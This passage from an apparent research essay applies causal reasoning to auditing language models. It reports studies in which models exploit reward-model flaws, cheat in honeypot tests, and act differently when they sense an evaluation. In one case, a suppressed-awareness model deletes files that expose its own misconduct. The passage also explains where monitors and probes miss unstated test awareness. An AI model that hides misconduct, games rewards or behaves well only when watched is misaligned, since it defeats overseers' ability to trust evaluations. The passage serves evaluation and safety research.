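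*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a second planted behaviour, a marker that the model should produce only in tests. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Saying that the model was deployed did much less. The paper suggests this is because a deployed model can still be tested. Steering vectors also worked less well than the prompt.

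The belief that a test is happening therefore looks like a component of nearly every sufficient cause of the marker, but only one of these interventions blocked it almost completely. An auditor who had tried only the deployment sentence might have concluded that the marker had many independent causes. We should also expect bottlenecks here, because in both models the experimenters deliberately tied one behaviour to one condition. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may depend less on any single condition.

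In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model something closer to a motive by training it to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They described 52 invented flaws in reward models to it and trained it to exploit most of them, and it went on to exploit the rest too. An auditor who found the objective could therefore have predicted exploits missing from a list of those seen in training. Three of four teams found the objective without being told what it was, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. The audit did not show that a single internal part serves the objective, so an auditor who finds the objective would need to do more to block it.

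The number of separate causes matters a great deal when there is no bottleneck. Suppose that an auditor finds each sufficient cause with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others:

| Separate sufficient causes | Chance of finding all of them | Success rate per cause needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 73% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 4% | 99.8% |

An auditor who finds each of ten causes with probability 0.9 misses one on average. If each cause depended on one of two bottlenecks, and the auditor found each bottleneck independently with the same probability, the chance of blocking all ten causes would be 81%.

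The assumption of independence probably fails in practice, because a method can miss several causes for the same reason. The chance of finding every cause would then usually be higher than in the table, but an audit that missed one cause would tend to leave several in place.

A missed cause can also be too rare to show up in testing. If one prompt in a million completes it, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt. A billion prompts in deployment would include about a thousand.

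In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, a co-author of several of the studies of patching and self-repair, made a broader case against relying on interpretability alone. He argued that neither interpretability nor testing from the outside is likely to detect deception with high reliability, partly because imperfect tools make it very hard to show that something is absent from a network. He still thought the tools worth developing as one layer of defence among several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also treats interpretability as one method among many, and warns that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding.

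If harm requires both a harmful output and the failure of a safeguard, then adding a safeguard makes harm less likely by adding a slice, the safeguard's failure, to every causal pie. Suppose an audit misses a dangerous cause 10% of the time and a separate monitor misses the resulting behaviour 20% of the time. If the two fail independently, both fail 2% of the time. The benefit shrinks if they depend on the same internal signal, because one error can then defeat both.

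### "We will see it coming by watching X"

A monitor that watches X for warning signs works only if X is a necessary cause, one that is active whenever the harmful behaviour occurs. In the running example no part is necessary, and a monitor that watches A misses every case in which {D, E} is complete on its own.

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever A or D is active catches every case, because each sufficient cause contains one of them. Removing all the parts on such a watch list would therefore also end the behaviour. The monitor will also raise false alarms, since A is sometimes active without B or C. Unlike removal, though, monitoring does not disturb the network, so it cannot activate a dormant backup.

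Many monitors read what a model writes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that these monitors will systematically miss test awareness if models act on it without stating it. Most of the open-weight models in that study almost never mentioned a test in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaving.

In one scenario, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works for a company and could delete files that reveal its own misconduct before a compliance scan. It refused, without mentioning a test. Anthropic then suppressed a direction that separates "undergoing testing" from "having a conversation", and the model deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested helped produce the refusal. A monitor that looked only for statements about testing would have found nothing in the original response.

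Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated investigator that read transcripts with the help of a tool for translating the model's activations into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, the model supported an emotionally dependent user over many months and behaved well throughout. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the translations repeatedly described the conversation as something a reward model would score.

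In other transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the translations suggested that it had already decided. If so, the visible reasoning did not help produce the action, and a monitor that waited for the reasoning to reach a conclusion would miss the actual decision. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic selected them because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning, so they show that such cases occur but not how often. Anthropic did not regard them as signs of significant misalignment.

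Reading activations directly also requires a reliable instrument. Researchers often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) repeats a warning that a probe for test awareness may respond to the prompt's format instead, so researchers should combine several measures. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out a deeper difficulty, which is that checking whether a probe works in deployment requires data from deployment. A probe could track a component of every sufficient cause in the laboratory and still miss a sufficient cause that only real users complete.

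### Looking for an unfamiliar cause

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed a monitor that does not need a list of dangerous causes. Researchers first explain why the model produces its usual output on inputs they trust. When a new input gives the same output, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, they treat the output as suspect.

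The standard illustration is an AI that guards a diamond. A camera normally shows the diamond because it is there, but the camera could also show it because someone has tampered with the picture:

picture of a diamond = (diamond present and camera working) or (someone has faked the picture)

The picture looks the same whether its ordinary cause or another cause produced it. A detector based only on the ordinary cause can still raise an alarm when the picture appears while that cause is incomplete. The auditor therefore needs to know the ordinary sufficient causes well, but does not need to know any others. This is attractive for safety because auditors have plenty of examples of ordinary behaviour to study and may have none of the worst behaviour.

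The same formula shows three ways the proposal could go wrong. If the trusted inputs leave out a harmless sufficient cause, the detector will raise false alarms. If a harmful cause was already at work on the trusted inputs, the detector will classify it as normal. If someone fakes the picture while the diamond is still in place, the picture is overdetermined. The ordinary explanation still accounts for it, so the detector raises no alarm, although the owner would surely want one.

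The proposal also needs better explanations than researchers can usually give. If an explanation is incomplete, in the sense used for circuits, an ordinary backup would look like an anomaly.

### "It behaved well for the right reason"

In a discussion of models that reason about how to score well, OpenAI states the aim plainly: developers want models to avoid misaligned actions because they are actually aligned. Let G stand for a sufficient cause of good conduct that consists of the model's values and ordinary circumstances, and T for one that includes recognising a test:

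good conduct = G or T

In a test, both G and T may be complete. In deployment, only G can be complete if the model correctly recognises ordinary use. Good conduct in a test therefore supports a claim of good conduct in deployment only if G was complete in the test and will be complete again in deployment. T may also have been complete in the test without weakening that support. Researchers can investigate whether G was complete by suppressing T and checking whether the good conduct continues.

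Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing various directions linked to test awareness:

| Evaluation | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

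Suppressing ten random directions in the honeypot evaluation produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model is not enough by itself to cause the effect. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypot prompts and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without suppression.

Sonnet 4.5 still behaved well on more than nine in ten honeypot prompts, whichever direction the experimenters suppressed. On those prompts, its good behaviour had a sufficient cause that did not include the suppressed direction. Suppression affected an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 more, and sometimes made it behave worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the improvement during training came from several mechanisms, only some of them related to test awareness.

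The 8% to 9% figure could be too low because suppressing one direction may leave others that carry the same information. By the removal rule, only suppressing them together would reveal the behaviour that depends on them. The figure could be too high because a suppressed direction might also carry something about ethics, which Anthropic considers unlikely but cannot rule out, or because steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

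Anthropic also suggests that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In that case the recognition and the principles belong to the same sufficient cause, and good conduct requires both. The model would be acting for the right reason, but its principles would not be enough by themselves in deployment, where nothing reminds it of them.

Test awareness seems to affect some behaviours more than others. In a passage quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, Anthropic reports that suppressing this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. An auditor therefore can't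 assume that a result for one behaviour applies to another.

A cue in the prompt can have a much larger effect. peralice added one line to a honeypot environment, saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour:

| Model | Share of attempts that cheat, without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line prevented about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating. Real users do not usually add such a line, so the 7% rate measured with it would be a poor guide to how often the model cheats for them. Fable 5.1 cheats more, but at least its rate is similar with or without the line.

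Models can also behave worse in tests than in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on decisions about warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Giving it the correct objective moved the results in the opposite direction from giving it an incorrect one.

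The gap therefore depended less on whether a model recognised a test than on what it thought the test was for. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For these models, the evaluations seem to have completed a sufficient cause of bad conduct that is less common in real use, so bad test results, like good ones, can be unrepresentative.

Developers have started to measure how often test awareness is present, but its effect is harder to measure. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that internal readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that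 Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust the results.

### What an auditor should report

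Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) observes that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. For claims about internal causes, a reader needs to know which parts the auditor removed together and which alone. The auditor's report should include the usual comparisons with separate removals and random sets, and the number of plausible combinations that nobody tested. Readers should not assume that an auditor who found one sufficient set also ruled out others, which takes much more work.

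The report should describe the prompts just as precisely. If a model misbehaves on none of 100 prompts, its rate of misbehaviour on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The result sets no limit on the rate for other kinds of prompts. Anthropic acknowledges, for instance, that its alignment evaluations of Sonnet 4.5 included no images and no conversations in languages other than English.

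Auditors can reduce the difference between testing and deployment by choosing more realistic prompts. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and tests how the new model continues them. The test is then more likely to complete the same sufficient causes as ordinary use, and the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. This method cannot cover uses that become common only after the new model's release.

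Finally, the auditor should state the logical form of the claim. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers name the exact quantity they are estimating, the kinds of intervention they have in mind, and the set of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart. For the arguments above, the difference between "some" and "every" does much of the work:

| Claim | Logical form | Evidence that could settle it |
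|---|---|---|
| X contributes to the behaviour | In some state of the other parts, removing X ends it | One joint removal that reveals X's effect can establish it |
| These prompts do not need X | On every prompt tested, the behaviour survives without X | Removing X on each of the prompts can establish it |
| Removing X fixes the model | On every deployment prompt, removing X prevents the behaviour | One failure refutes it, and successes support it only for similar prompts |
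| Watching X is enough | The behaviour never occurs while X is inactive | One case of the behaviour without X refutes it |
| The model behaves well for the right reason | The same sufficient cause is complete in the test and in deployment | Suppress the rival causes in the test, and check that the remaining one is complete in real use |

To write the honeypot result for Sonnet 4.5 this way, the experimenters would report that on 100 English prompts, suppressing any one of the tested directions left at least 91% of the model's responses free of misaligned actions. They would also report what happened when they suppressed several directions together, or that they had not tried this.
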